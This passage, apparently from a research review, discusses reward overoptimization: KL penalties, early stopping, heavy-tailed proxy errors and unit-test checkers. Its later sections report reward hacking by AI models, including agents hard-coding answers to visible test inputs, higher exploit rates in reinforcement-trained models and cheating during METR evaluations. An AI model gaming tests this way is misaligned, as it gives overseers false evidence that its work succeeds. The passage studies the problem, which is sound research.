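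Two further assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to current systems. The first is that the objective is fixed in advance. In practice, a developer can collect new labels as the agent acts, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising way to avoid the problem. The second is that the agent fully optimizes its reward, whereas developers usually stop training a language model early and then deploy it with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe.

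The theorem gives a plausible reason why a proxy that is good enough for today's policies could fail with a far more capable policy. It doesn't show how much data a given increase in capability requires, because it compares only an agent that knows nothing with one that knows everything.

### Stopping early and staying close

A developer can also stop optimizing before the damage starts, as with overfitting. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on information, however small, optimizing some proxy within that limit gently enough improves on the starting point. Their result requires that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

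A KL penalty is the usual way to limit optimization pressure during training. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. At any given KL divergence, the penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, widening the gap between them. Its only effect on the gold score was to make it level off sooner, as stopping early would have done.

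They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In other experiments, Coste and colleagues prevented the decline by combining a small penalty with a conservative ensemble, while Liu and colleagues found that a penalty did not prevent it.

Limiting optimization pressure too much can also prevent most of the available improvement. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a direct-verdict judge with five strengths of regularization, which holds the policy near its starting point. The peak gold rating rose from about 360 with the strongest regularization to about 1,120 with the weakest. By the usual Elo formula, the higher-rated policy would win about 99% of comparisons between the two. In these runs, the strongest regularization prevented far more improvement than harm, although longer training might have changed that.

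Choosing when to stop is also harder than with ordinary overfitting, because held-out comparisons don't show when the policy starts to get worse. The developer has to keep collecting human judgments of the policy's newest responses. If the raters share the reward model's mistakes, their ratings may keep rising after true quality has started to fall.

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may provide almost no protection. Suppose one response in a billion has a proxy score above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats. If one response in $10^{15}$ scores above 100,000, writing those 0.01% of the time gives the same 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.0024 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the proxy reward can grow this way without limit while the KL divergence shrinks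 to zero. The policy then barely differs from the starting one, so it gains almost no true value.

The reward models that the paper tested did not allow such a favorable trade-off. Using the highest-scoring text from the search 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Capping the reward would also prevent the problem, but it can create another. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

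Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting an AI system's capability also limits what it can achieve. The main attraction of rewarding outcomes is that a system might find a cure for a disease that nobody knows how to treat. A policy that stays close to what people already do is unlikely to find one.

### Tests written in code

Programmed checkers replace the reward model with code. A unit test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. It has no trained parameters, so it can't overfit preference labels. But tests cover only some of the cases in which the program should work, and a policy can overfit those tests.

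Adding tests can be a very effective cure. Suppose each of a thousand faulty programs fails on 5% of real uses, and the tests are a random sample of those uses. A faulty program has a $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, chance of passing 100 tests, so about six of the thousand pass them all. With 225 tests, the chance that even one program passes them all is below 1%. For a million faulty programs, 360 tests are enough to keep that chance below 1%.

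A thousand times as much search therefore requires only 60% more tests, so the proxy can easily improve fast enough to match this kind of search if a developer can draw tests from real uses. By the rule of Aouad and colleagues, a thousand times as many best-of-n samples would require about a thousand times as many comparisons.

The calculation assumes that whoever writes the programs can't see the tests. An agent that can read them could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. Hidden tests would expose such a program, but adding more visible ones wouldn't prevent it. Rare faults also take many more tests to find, and the tests won't check any requirement their author forgot.

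*SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. Weaker models did substantially worse on the hidden tests, while stronger models had a smaller gap that never fully closed. More capable models thus exploited the visible tests less, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues often found. A stronger model may be better at working out what the tests are meant to check. But the models differ in more than capability, so the trend doesn't show that capability caused the improvement.

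Training pressure may affect exploit rates more than model size does. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey, compares DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, with R1-Zero, a version given further reinforcement learning. On a test of models that use tools, V3 exploited flaws in the task 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The survey calls this evidence suggestive because it covers one family of models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also finds higher exploit rates in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and near-zero rates in models that developers had aligned for public use.

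In the same benchmark, each task is a chain of steps, and exploit rates rose sharply when chains reached five steps. An agent can check its own intermediate results in the first four steps. The fifth is the first to involve hidden data or a grader that recomputes the answer. Hidden tests protect the measurement, but they may also make a shortcut more attractive to an agent that can't tell whether its honest answer will pass.

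Cheating can also make it unclear what a test result measures. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.
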